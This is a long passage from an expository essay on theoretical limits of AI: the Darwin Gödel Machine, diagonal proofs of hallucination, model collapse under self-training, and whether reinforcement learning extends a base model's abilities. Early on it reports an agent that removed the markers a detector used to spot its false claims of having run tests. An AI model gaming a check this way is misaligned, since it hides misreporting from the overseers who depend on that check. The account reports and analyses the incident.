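Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical self-improving systems have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees and rely on statistical tests. A leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced in 2025.

It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent changes its own code based on its record of failed tasks, and the system tests the new version on programming problems. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system favors high-scoring agents but sometimes picks weaker ones, because a change that looks useless at first may make a later one possible.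 The language model stays the same throughout.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive improved less. Newer language models score far higher on both tests, but the gains over the starting agent show that this process produced large improvements without proof or a perfect certifier.

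These are still improvements in a bounded score. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the detector used to spot such claims. Zhang and colleagues also note that the system still depends on external benchmarks and human-designed evaluation criteria. It therefore doesn't show that an AI system can judge its own progress unaided.

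### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

The certifier proof constructs its contrary program by diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies the same technique to language models.

The proof is set in a "formal world" where a function f gives the only correct answer to every possible question. A model trains on questions paired with their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

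We can construct a world in which every model on a list hallucinates by writing the models' answers in a table and choosing correct answers that differ from those on the diagonal. In this small example, every answer is a number, and each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **7** | 2 | 5 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **4** | 9 |
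| Model 2 | 1 | 3 | **6** |
| Truth | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, however long the list is. The list can include every stage of a model's training, so more training doesn't help. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making the true answer to each question differ from the answers of every model numbered up to and including that question's number. Each model is then wrong about its own question and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

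The proof defines the correct answers only after the models' answers are fixed. It shows that for every model there is some possible world in which the model errs, which does not establish that every model errs in the actual world. Xu and colleagues extend the result to the actual world by arguing that the formal world is part of it. They also list specific problems that some or all models cannot solve, such as deciding whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard language for mathematics, follows from another. No program can do this in every case. Models, like all other software, are therefore bound to fail on some real questions.

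A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but say that the argument applies once the model answers a question outside its training data.

They exempt models that receive information about the truth from sources other than training examples, such as a search engine or a database. Web Directions notes that popular accounts dropped this exemption, although it covers most of the ways people now use language models. But a language model with a calculator is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to the two together. A database that people keep correcting is different, because it supplies new facts about the world.

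### How infinitely many errors can be negligible

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors people see. They mainly argue that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but a user will see an error only about once in a million questions.

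They prove that, whatever the truth is and however often each question comes up, there is a training method that makes the probability of an error as small as desired, given enough correct training data. The result assumes that each question has the same probability in training and in use.

The proof uses rote memorisation, a method that stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about language, no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

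Their theorem therefore shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent, but it doesn't show that any real model's errors are rare. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations do cause trouble, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm. Developers can work on both, whereas they can't remove a limit proved by a diagonal argument.

### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

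Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that even if a program with human-like or human-level cognition exists, no learner could find it in a reasonable time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and human responses. She may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, within a size limit, that picks a suitable response slightly more often than chance, and she only has to succeed with some modest probability. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable, meaning that the resources it takes become astronomical as the situations get more complex.

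The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no small program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer has to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can solve it if a standard conjecture in computer science is true.

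Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect predictor exists, and if it repeatedly failed to, she would conclude that none does. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys" of human cognition, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This makes their conclusion hard to refute, because they can put any apparent success down to weak testing.

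Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the proof's flaw to the distribution of the data. The informal problem concerns examples of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those samples, and so might not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists already believed.

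Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same substitution works for telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is easy to learn at any size. This second example answers the possible objection that ImageNet is a narrow task of fixed size.

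van Rooij and colleagues also argue that real engineers face a harder problem than Dr Ingenia, since they lack her perfect data. That would follow if every change to the real problem had made it easier. As Guerzhoy points out, the requirement to cope with arbitrary distributions may have made it harder.

Finding human behaviour that is hard to learn might repair the proof. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including some forms of encryption, and nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that the failure to predict such messages is not interesting, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Proving that human-like behaviour is or is not learnable would require a precise definition of it, which nobody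 has supplied.

### No free lunch, in four questions

A small example shows a general weakness of theorems about learning every possible task. Suppose a task consists of four yes-or-no questions, and a learner sees the answers to the first three and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible tasks, one for each pattern of answers. Whatever the first three answers are, the fourth is "yes" in one task and "no" in another, so every prediction rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16.

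| Rule for the fourth answer | All 16 tasks | The 2 tasks where every answer is the same | The 2 tasks where the answers alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the third answer | 8 right | 2 right | 0 right |
| Reverse the third answer | 8 right | 0 right | 2 right |
| Always predict "yes" | 8 right | 1 right | 1 right |

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, a general version of which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996. Averaged over all possible tasks, every learner does exactly as well as guessing. But if only tasks with constant answers occur, the rule "repeat the third answer" is always right. With 30 questions instead of four, there are about a billion possible patterns, and nearly all of them look like coin tosses, so an average over all of them mostly measures performance on noise.

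A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, process every part of an image in the same way. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists no-free-lunch theorems for learning and optimisation alongside "free lunch" results for certain other settings, so the formal result depends on which tasks count as possible.

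Positive claims about an AI system need the same qualification. Majumdar argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs and what resources the system may use. This also applies to people, who are good at the tasks their surroundings and culture present and poor at many others, such as long arithmetic.

Guerzhoy, citing the philosopher David Hume, notes that whether learning from examples works at all depends on facts about the world. Anyone who argues that it must fail for human behaviour therefore needs evidence about human behaviour, which a theorem about arbitrary distributions cannot provide.

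## Model collapse and the claimed proof that self-training cannot improve a model

Language models now write some of the text that developers collect to train new models. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Zenil's paper uses this effect to argue against recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

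### Nine generations of a small language model

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, and trained the next generation of the model on this artificial text. They continued for nine generations and ran each experiment five times.

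The measure was perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose again in later generations, although the models still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled continuation about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

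The experiment probably exaggerated the narrowing because the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This made rare wording scarcer in the artificial text than ordinary random sampling would have.

Random sampling loses rare items. Suppose a phrase has a probability of one in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 phrases. The chance that the phrase never appears is 37%. If it doesn't, a successor that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation copies the frequencies in a fixed number of samples from the one before, a distribution over a finite list eventually shrinks to a single item.

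A related proof covers bell curves. Over successive generations, the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. Both proofs assume that each generation is trained only on the output of the previous one.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed that assumption. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In one condition, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. In the other, they added the output to everything already collected. Each generation started from scratch. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data here came from a model.)

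The loss on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but with accumulation it stayed level or fell for every model size tested. Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so a further test used equally large sets of only new synthetic stories. The loss still rose, but more slowly than with replacement, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. The performance of a model that generates molecular shapes held steady over eight generations of accumulation. For a model that generates faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

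Their theorem concerns linear regression, but estimating an average is a simpler case that shows why it holds. Suppose the first generation estimates a population's average from n real samples. Its error has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the population's variance. If each later generation uses n samples drawn only from its predecessor, it adds an independent error with the same variance, so after t generations the total variance is tσ²/n.

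With accumulation, the newest batch is 1/t of the data, so its new error moves the average only 1/t as far and adds 1/t² as much variance. The total variance is σ²/n times (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times σ²/n. If the training set grows at the same rate but consists only of samples from the latest model, the sum in parentheses becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

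### Zenil's update rule

Zenil and colleagues describe self-training with one rule. Let P be the distribution of real data and Q_t the distribution that the model has learned by step t. The next model trains on the mixture

P′_t = α_t·P + (1 − α_t)·Q_t

where α_t is the exogenous share, the fraction of the training data that comes from outside. If α_t is 5%, and a word makes up 2% of real text and 1% of the model's text, it makes up 1.05% of the mixture. The next model is the distribution closest to the mixture according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. Minimising the usual training loss has the same effect.

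The argument assumes that α_t shrinks towards zero. An earlier version of the paper derived from this assumption that the model's output would lose entropy, becoming less varied, and that its average would drift away from the true one in a random walk. That version extended the argument to groups of models that train on one another's output, and concluded that self-training leads to an "implosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

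The current version corrects several of these claims:

| Subject | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous share | Must stay above zero permanently | May vanish if its cumulative effect is unlimited |
| Autonomy | Means relying mainly on the system's own output | Is compatible with experiments, instruments and independent checks |
| Generative AI and new knowledge | Such systems only recombine what is in their data | A neural network may produce new propositions |
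| Main conclusion | Self-training makes models collapse | Imitating its own output does not by itself improve a model |

The current conclusion is much easier to defend, because a model that perfectly copies its predecessor is no better than it, and nothing in the copying rule favours a better model over a worse one.

### Entropy falls on average, not at every step

With unlimited samples and no outside data, the best fit to Q_t is Q_t itself, so the distribution and its entropy stay the same. Entropy decays because of finite sampling, and even then only on average.

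Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and its successor copies the frequencies in ten samples. The rare answer has a 35% chance of disappearing, a 39% chance of appearing exactly once, which leaves the distribution unchanged, and a 26% chance of appearing more often, which nearly always raises entropy. The sampling argument therefore doesn't establish a strict loss at each step.

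The current version proves the average result with a simpler measure of diversity, the probability that two random draws differ. With N samples, one round of copying multiplies the expected value of this measure by 1 − 1/N. In the example, it falls from 0.18 to 0.162 on average. If N stays fixed, the expected value approaches zero over repeated rounds. But if N grows from round to round as 4, 9, 16 and so on, the expected value approaches half its starting value instead, even without any outside data.

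These formulas also assume a model that works like a table of frequencies. A neural network can give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, which may restore variety or introduce new errors. Experiments are needed to test whether the network's diversity shrinks at the calculated rate.

Entropy decay also reduces drift. The random walk depends on new sampling error at every step, but a model that has lost its variety produces nearly identical samples, whose average hardly varies. In the bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, the spread shrinks so fast that the average settles in almost every run, usually at the wrong value. The expected squared distance still grows without limit because the spread becomes very large in rare runs.

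### What the data-processing inequality leaves open

Zenil and colleagues also use the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. A photocopy of a blurred photograph can't show more of the scene than the photograph does. Applied to self-training, the inequality seems to show that a successor can never contain more information about the world than the model whose output it was trained on.

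The information in this theorem is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The update rule takes the true distribution P as fixed, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information between P and any model is zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. The inequality is useful only if we treat P as random, as if it were drawn from a range of possibilities. Zenil and colleagues do this in a proposition about the unknown mechanism that produced the data. That proposition is correct, and it means that self-training without new evidence cannot add information about the mechanism.

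But a model can improve without adding information in this sense. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority answer among 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time, and a successor trained on majority answers would keep most of that gain. This procedure uses no outside signal at any stage, but it makes the model worse on questions it usually gets wrong, lowering 40% accuracy to about 2%, so the net effect depends on the mix of questions.

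Computation can also bring out what the data already imply. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in Shannon's theory the factors add no information for someone who knows the number, even though finding them takes work. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined a measure of "usable" information that counts only what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Unlike mutual information, this measure can increase when data are processed.

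In the current version of his paper, Zenil accepts this point and includes an experiment on it. The experiment tested how well several methods could predict the rest of sequences generated by small programs, given the same opening stretch. A transformer scored 54%. A method that searched for programs consistent with the opening, and gave them all equal weight, scored 75%. Three methods based on algorithmic probability, which favours short programs and which Zenil has long advocated, scored between 64% and 72%. The experiment therefore supports program search more than it supports a preference for short programs. Zenil and colleagues add that it doesn't show that transformers can't do such a search.

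### An outside share that vanishes without causing drift

The earlier proof of drift follows the average μ_t of the model's distribution. If μ_P is the true average and ξ_t is the sampling error at step t, then

μ_{t+1} = (1 − α_t)·μ_t + α_t·μ_P + ξ_t

At each step, the outside data pull the average a fraction α_t of the way back to the truth. According to the proof, this pull disappears as α_t goes to zero, leaving a random walk whose variance grows in proportion to t. However, a pull that weakens at every step can still add up to a complete correction.

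For example, if we ignore sampling error and the model starts 10 units from the truth, outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on reduce the error to 5, then 3.3, then 2.5, and to 0.1 after 99 steps. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below 5. The shares approach zero in both cases, but only the first sequence adds up to infinity. An inequality in the earlier version has the same implication. It says that the distance from the truth after each update is at most 1 − α_t times the previous distance, plus a term for imperfect learning.

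Sampling error makes the number of samples matter too. Take α_t = 1/t, so that the first generation trains only on real data, and write e_t for the error μ_t − μ_P. The update becomes

e_{t+1} = (1 − 1/t)·e_t + ξ_t

Multiplying by t gives t·e_{t+1} = (t − 1)·e_t + t·ξ_t. Each step therefore adds t·ξ_t to a running total, and after t steps

e_{t+1} = (1·ξ₁ + 2·ξ₂ + … + t·ξ_t) / t

If every generation trains on n samples, each ξ has variance σ²/n. The variance of the error is then σ²/n times (1² + 2² + … + t²)/t², which is about σ²t/(3n) for large t. This variance grows a third as fast as it would with no outside data, but it keeps growing, so the earlier version is right about this case.

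If generation t trains on nt samples instead, the variance of ξ_t is σ²/(nt). The variance of the error is then σ²/n times (1 + 2 + … + t)/t², which approaches σ²/(2n) as t grows. The exogenous share is the same as before, but the average stays near the truth, so a vanishing share is not enough to cause the claimed drift.

The table gives the variance of the error as a multiple of σ²/n. It holds σ² fixed, so no loss of variety stops the drift.

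| Training data for generation t | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n samples, all from the latest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| n samples, a share 1/t fresh real data | 1 | 3.9 | 33.8 | 334 |
| nt samples, all from the latest model | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| nt samples, a share 1/t fresh real data | 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| nt samples, accumulated from one real batch | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

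In all but the last row, only generation 1 trains entirely on real data, and later generations depend on the data that arrives afterwards. In the fourth row, 1/t of the nt samples are real, so every generation gets n fresh real samples even though their share shrinks towards zero. The third row agrees with *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which found that without real data the number of samples has to grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse. The same paper treats recursive training as a random walk and derives the probability that a model ends up better than the one trained on real data. This can happen because a random walk sometimes moves towards its target, but nothing in the process selects those moves.

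The last row corresponds to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation, which starts with one real batch and adds an equal synthetic batch each time. The real share is therefore 1/t, which eventually falls below any positive level. Zenil's earlier version wrongly explained their result by saying that the exogenous share stays above some positive level. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' molecule experiment ran for only eight generations, when the share was still about an eighth, but their theorem covers any number of generations. In that theorem, the error stays bounded because old data remain in the training set and each new batch counts for less.

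The current version drops the requirement of a positive share and gives its own counterexample, in which α_t is 1/(t + 2), the number of samples is (t + 2)², and the error shrinks to zero. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero whenever the shares add up to infinity and the number of outside samples per generation grows without limit.

### Autonomy does not require isolation

Even a correct theorem about vanishing outside data would apply to self-improving AI only if that AI's outside data also vanished. The earlier version claimed that it would, calling α_t → 0 the "autonomy requirement" of arguments for a technological singularity, in which AI improvement accelerates beyond human control. On this view, an autonomous system must eventually "rely predominantly on its own outputs".

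But "predominantly" doesn't mean "entirely in the limit". A system that takes 90% of its training data from itself relies predominantly on its own output, though its exogenous share is still 10%. More importantly, a system can learn from the world without people. A robotic laboratory that chooses its own experiments may need no human help for months, yet its measurements come from those experiments rather than from its model of chemistry.

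Zenil and colleagues now distinguish autonomy from what they call epistemic closure, where a system's examples, goals and evaluations all come from the same model. The share of training data that comes from outside a model also does not measure every outside influence on it. If a model writes a million programs and trains on those that pass a test, all of the training text is its own, but the test has determined which programs it learns from.

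Another small experiment compared closed and open loops on program-generated sequences. The closed loop, which trained on its own conclusions, ended with 54% accuracy on outside tests and found the exact program in 2% of cases. With independent checks of randomly chosen predictions, accuracy reached 99%, and the system found the program in 88% of cases. Choosing which predictions to check raised both figures to 100%. All three systems agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not show which ones were improving. The closed loop stagnated rather than collapsed, which fits the current version's claim better than the earlier one's.

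### How far an imperfect verifier can help

The earlier version had a second bridge premise, that verifiers can't prevent collapse in self-training in open-ended domains such as language and physical reality. A verifier is a procedure that judges whether an output is correct. Zenil and colleagues argued that success in games depends on a perfect verifier, that a learned verifier would collapse just as the model does, and that the model would tend to exploit flaws in a simple fixed test.

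They made a large exemption for domains where a formal, executable environment determines the truth. *NOVA* (2026), which proves other limits on discovery by AI, cites two examples. AlphaGo Zero was able to become superhuman at the board game Go through self-play because the rules determine who has won. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games, so its exogenous share would be zero under a rule that counts only outside data.

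Outside such domains, an imperfect verifier can still help, so it doesn't follow from the lack of a perfect verifier that no verifier helps. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 69% are right. If 69% of the next model's solutions are also right and the verifier's mistakes are random, a second round of filtering raises the figure to 95%. But if the verifier makes the same mistakes about the same solutions every time, the second round removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 69%.

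In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that, in linear regression, filtering synthetic data with an external verifier prevents collapse and can improve the model at first. In the long run, though, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which may be wrong. They also retrained an image model for 40 rounds, starting from 500 real images, and found that filtering prevented collapse. A biased verifier therefore limits how good the model can become, but that limit may be well above where the model started.

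*Beyond Model Collapse* argues that verifiers are useful because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But a model can be good at a task without being good at judging it. In the paper's experiments with news summaries, using the stronger Llama 3 to select summaries for training the weaker Llama 2 didn't help, whereas selection with access to the correct answers beat training on the full set of human-written summaries.

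A model may even be able to act as its own verifier. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model discard its low-confidence outputs. With neither this filter nor enough real data, the error in their setting grows exponentially. They prove that, under their conditions, the filter alone prevents collapse even when all the training data are synthetic. This contradicts the blanket claim that a learned verifier must collapse along with the model.

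Preventing collapse achieves less than continued improvement would, and the method works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that training a model on its own labels has long been known to make it overconfident, because early mistakes reinforce themselves. A filter based on confidence would then let more mistakes through. *NOVA* has a theorem about a related danger, that reinforcing the first outputs a system accepts can permanently remove its chance of finding others. In its model of retraining, keeping some of the original distribution in every round prevents this.

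### New mathematics and the claim about new knowledge

In the earlier version, Zenil and colleagues also called current generative AI "fundamentally" analytic. Immanuel Kant distinguished analytic judgements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from synthetic ones, which add something that the concepts alone don't contain. Zenil and colleagues argued that current generative AI could recombine patterns in its training data but not synthesise new knowledge.

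Mathematical results from autumn 2026 contradict this claim. In November, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, three computer scientists published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a network with the least total weight. The problem had been open for decades, and the three wrote that an AI model had produced the main ideas. In December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with a main result proved in Lean.

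A defender could reply that proving a theorem adds nothing new because the theorem is already implicit in its axioms, but then no human proof has added anything new either. The reply would also conflict with the earlier version's own examples, in which 7 + 5 = 12 is synthetic, as Kant held, and the result of running a program is new.

These discoveries are consistent with the theorems about closed loops, but they show that the theorems' assumptions don't describe the AI systems that produce new mathematics. The models had learned from human mathematics, and Lean checks a proof independently of the model that wrote it.

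The current version calls the Kantian distinction only an analogy and says that self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", meaning the construction and testing of explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms. The definition covers neural networks of any design that do this, including the systems behind the new mathematics, so their success can't count against the claim. A more testable prediction would be that no series of models trained only on its own output, with no outside check, will keep improving on tests that others set and score. Majority voting can produce a first gain under those conditions, but the prediction would be false if such gains continued over many generations and extended to questions that the first model usually got wrong.

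## Whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own output but adds an outside check. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program may compare the final answer with a known one or, for code, run tests. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

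Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model, the version before this training, could already do. They support the claim with a measured pattern and a partial theorem.

### Counting any success in k attempts

The measurements use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

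pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. The trained model solves A in 80% of attempts and B in 0.01%.

| Attempts (k) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |
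| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% |

With one attempt, the trained model is almost four times as good as the base model. The base model overtakes it at nine attempts, because the trained model has nearly lost the ability to solve B. Most users care about the first row because they want one answer they can trust. The lower rows show which problems a model can solve at all.

### Base models that catch up

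In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME, an American competition. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and mathematics problems with images gave similar results.

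In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model had solved, and for five of six hard AIME problems. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain the pattern.

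Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning abilities of models trained with reinforcement learning "remain bounded by those of their base models". They limited this conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training could eventually overcome the limit. A small model trained instead on solutions written by a stronger model did beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

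### Why zero probability is a weak limit

The theoretical argument is about a model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised version of the training in which every correct output becomes more probable by the same factor. If 1% of a model's outputs are correct, and training makes each of them 100 times as probable relative to each incorrect one, the correct share rises to about 50%. But a correct output that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the factor. Sampling has the same limitation, because a model can't earn a reward for an answer it never produces.

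This reasoning is valid, but its bridge premise is false for ordinary language models. They calculate each token's probability with an exponential function, which is always positive, so every text within the length limit has a nonzero probability, including any correct solution that fits. Sampling software often sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but a developer can turn this off. The paper's subtitle originally read that RLVR "may not" escape its origin, and it now reads "may or may not".

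Very small probabilities still matter because training uses a limited number of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and gets 16 attempts each time the problem comes up, it has a 0.0016% chance of earning any reward each time. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that when all the attempts fail, they receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Researchers also can't easily tell such a small probability from zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700.

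Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) made this practical barrier precise in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, for simplified models in which only the last layer learns. If the base model gives the correct answer with reasonable probability, training needs a manageable number of attempts. If it does no better than random guessing, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A checker that judges every token as the model writes it removes the exponential growth, so the barrier depends on the reward as well as on the base model. Similarly, a lock with 20 dials of ten digits has 10²⁰ combinations, but a thief needs at most 200 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit.

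Neither argument explains why trained models lose the ability to solve some problems. In the idealised version, every correct output gains probability, so pass@k can never fall. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models this loss of ability by assuming that problems share a set of solution strategies. Training that favours a strategy useful for many problems can then take probability away from a strategy that only a few problems need.

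### Longer training and more attempts

ProRL, a method from Nvidia, prolongs reinforcement learning. A penalty normally keeps the trained model close to a reference copy of the base model, and ProRL periodically updates that copy so the model can keep changing. Its developers reported that the method expanded the range of problems a model could solve, especially on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

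Wu and colleagues, who include several of those developers, retested a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model using up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The table gives the base model's score first, then the ProRL model's.

| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 32%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0%, 88% | 25%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
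| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2%, 10% | 19%, 29% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 30%, 30% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |

With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved all the dice problems that had seemed, at 128 attempts, to be solvable only after ProRL training. Only boxnet still showed a large gain from ProRL at the highest number of attempts, and that gain may partly reflect formatting. The ProRL model had trained on this collection of puzzles and had learned the required answer format, whereas the base model often broke it. Wu and colleagues corrected many such answers but still list formatting as a possible source of the gains.

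On more standard tests, with 2,048 or 8,192 attempts per question, a later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model didn't, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found a similar result by comparing 20 trained models, including that later ProRL model, with the reasoning models they started from. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model if the starting model failed it just eight times, which makes it easy for training to appear to add new abilities. Even so, newly solved problems, minus newly failed ones, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the other gains came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. In a smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64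 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

*AuXSpec* (2026) found a clear gain on a more specialised task, writing formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% before it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The starting model might therefore catch up with many more attempts, as the base model did on the dice problems.

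### Learning to combine skills

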